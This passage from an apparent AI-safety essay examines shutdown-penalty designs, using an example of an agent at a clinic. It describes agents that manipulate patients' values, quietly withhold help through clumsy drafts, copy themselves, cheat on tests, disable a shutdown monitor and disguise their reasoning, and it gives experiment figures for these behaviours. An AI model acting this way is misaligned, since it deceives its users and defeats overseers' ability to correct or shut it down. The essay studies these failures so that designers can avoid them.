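An agent could also lower the fallback loss by changing what people care about. Suppose patients value being treated by a nurse who knows them, and this accounts for 15 of the 100 points in V_never. The agent's arrival leads those nurses to leave, so V_off is 85 and the fallback loss is 15. The agent then persuades patients that it doesn't matter who treats them. By their new values, V_never and V_off are both 85 and the loss is zero, although no nurse has come back.

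Carey and Everitt point out that an agent meeting all three of their conditions couldn't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown, but it could still influence people's mood, their preferences or their instructions about other matters, as long as it did enough good to make up for any harm. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* similarly describes an agent that provably meets all of the paper's six requirements for accepting correction but may still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

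The designer could keep using the values patients had before the agent arrived, which keeps the loss at 15. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and after ten years the agent would be protecting preferences that nobody holds. The designer could instead run a trial with a comparison group. If patients at clinics without the agent now also value a familiar nurse less, at 10, the designer can set the loss at 10. The agent then gains nothing by persuading its own patients, unless its influence reaches the other clinics.

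### Help that the agent holds back

An agent with this penalty may also refuse help that people reasonably want. Suppose a clerk who hates writing letters asks the agent to draft all of them. This would raise V_on by 4 but lower V_off by 3, because the clerk would get out of practice. With λ at 2, the agent's score would change by 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, so it would decline. But if the clerk thinks there is a 5% chance of a shutdown, the clerk is right to want the help, because accepting it is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 3 = 3.65 on average.

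An open refusal would at least let the clerk complain. But the agent could get the same result by writing clumsy drafts, or by adding so many reminders about keeping in practice that the clerk stops asking. A rule against false statements wouldn't prevent either.

Carey and Everitt's three conditions would also fail to rule out an agent that withholds help. Suppose the agent holds back enough to leave people at 110 instead of 130, while V_off is 100. It obeys shutdown orders, a well-informed owner sensibly keeps it running, and a shutdown would leave people no worse off than if they had never had it. The agent meets all three conditions because they compare the help it gives with shutdown, not with the help it could have given.

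The best response is to let people waive the penalty for losses that fall on themselves. Once the clerk has agreed to get out of practice, the agent's score for drafting the letters rises from −2 to 4. But because each waiver is worth 4 to the agent, it might ask for one several times a day or understate the risk. The clinic could instead ask its staff twice a year which skills they want to keep, using a form that the agent neither writes nor delivers. A clerk who changes their mind between forms would have to wait or ask a manager, which is probably a tolerable nuisance.

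### What a trained system learns from a penalty

The agents discussed so far work out which action gives the highest score and take it. Developers usually build language-model agents differently, by rewarding some of the model's outputs during training and adjusting its weights to make similar outputs more likely. The penalty would be part of that reward, but the trained agent would not necessarily choose actions to avoid it.

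Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. It doesn't automatically make the robot want the button pressed. When two things always occur together in training, the agent could learn to respond to either one. If the rewarded destination is the only red object around, an agent that learns to go there may just as well have learned to go to red objects.

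A clinic's agent could learn the wrong lesson in the same way. Suppose the developer trains it in simulated clinics and calculates the penalty by checking for an up-to-date copy of the records in the old program's format. The agent learns to make such copies. It then goes to work at a clinic where the old program no longer runs, and keeps making copies that protect no one because nobody can open them. It does this because the habit kept the penalty low in training, not because it is trying to cheat.

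This argument is partly reassuring, because a system that doesn't aim for a low penalty has no reason to look for clever ways to get one. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner also says that current models often complete tasks in ways their developers didn't intend, for example by writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking systems more likely, partly because language models read about reward before reward-based training begins.

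Training can also produce loopholes without any scheming by the agent. If some agents happen to leave a copy of themselves running and score better as a result, training makes that behaviour more common. Hudson trained agents in a small grid where they had to cross a square that sometimes triggered a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disabled the requests. An agent that has to accept every request has a reason to press the button first, while one that earns enough for accepting requests has a reason to trigger more of them. Hudson tested a standard agent, one forced to accept requests, and others given small or large bonuses for accepting. These agents rarely or never behaved as intended. Hudson's own method usually succeeded. It rewards an action by how good it would be if the agent could freely refuse shutdown, and adds a small bonus for accepting shutdown anyway.

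Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected an intention to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code. In some runs, Hudson told them how to disable the monitor. In other runs, the instructions gave them a version of the goal that followed the method from the grid.

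| Instructions | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, monitor can be disabled | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Hudson's version of the goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Under the threat of shutdown, the cheating rate was still around 90%, and many models responded to the threat by attacking or evading the monitor. Every group worked under a monitor, so the experiment doesn't show how much the threat reduced cheating. Hudson's version of the goal almost eliminated the evasion, but the models cheated as much as before and were mostly open about it.

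These results come from instructions, not from training with a penalty, so they are only indirect evidence about what a trained agent would do. They still suggest that the clinic's developer should calculate the penalty from what happens at the clinic when the agent is off, rather than from the agent's written reasoning. If the developer penalized the agent whenever its reasoning mentioned making itself hard to replace, the agent might stop mentioning it but keep doing it. The developer should also test the finished agent at clinics that differ from the ones in training, including some where the usual backup format is useless.

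### Which problems better data would solve

Some of these problems would remain even if the designer knew V_on, V_off and V_never exactly for every possible plan and the trained agent maximized its score, because they come from the choice of quantity. The agent would still install a copy of itself if V_off counted the copy. The booking agent and the records agent would still have penalties of zero, and a trial with 140 clinics in each group would only confirm those zeros more precisely. The agent would still refuse to draft the clerk's letters, and it would still gain by changing patients' values if the designer used their latest values. Designers need to settle how to define the quantity before they spend money on measuring it.

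Exact knowledge would remove the estimation problems, so the agent couldn't benefit from overconfident staff or from a copy that nobody had found. Any real system would still have the training problems, because a correct penalty can produce the wrong habit, and a penalty that depends on a monitor can lead the agent to hide what it does.

Estimation errors matter most if the agent's obedience also depends on the estimates. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies an AI that follows shutdown orders because they tell it something about what people want. In one example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the AI's reward function. In half of those cases, the AI ignores the order to shut down and people lose 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the 2 they could gain at best. Forcing the AI to shut down when told to, whatever it has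 calculated, lets people gain 0.9 on average, but the expected loss returns if the AI can avoid the situations where the order works.

The same applies to a penalty on the fallback loss. An agent with a faulty estimate of V_off might conclude that a shutdown would be terrible for its patients and so ignore the order. Carey recommends making shutdown depend on as little as possible, for example on one small, verified piece of code. The clinic's off switch should therefore not depend on the penalty.
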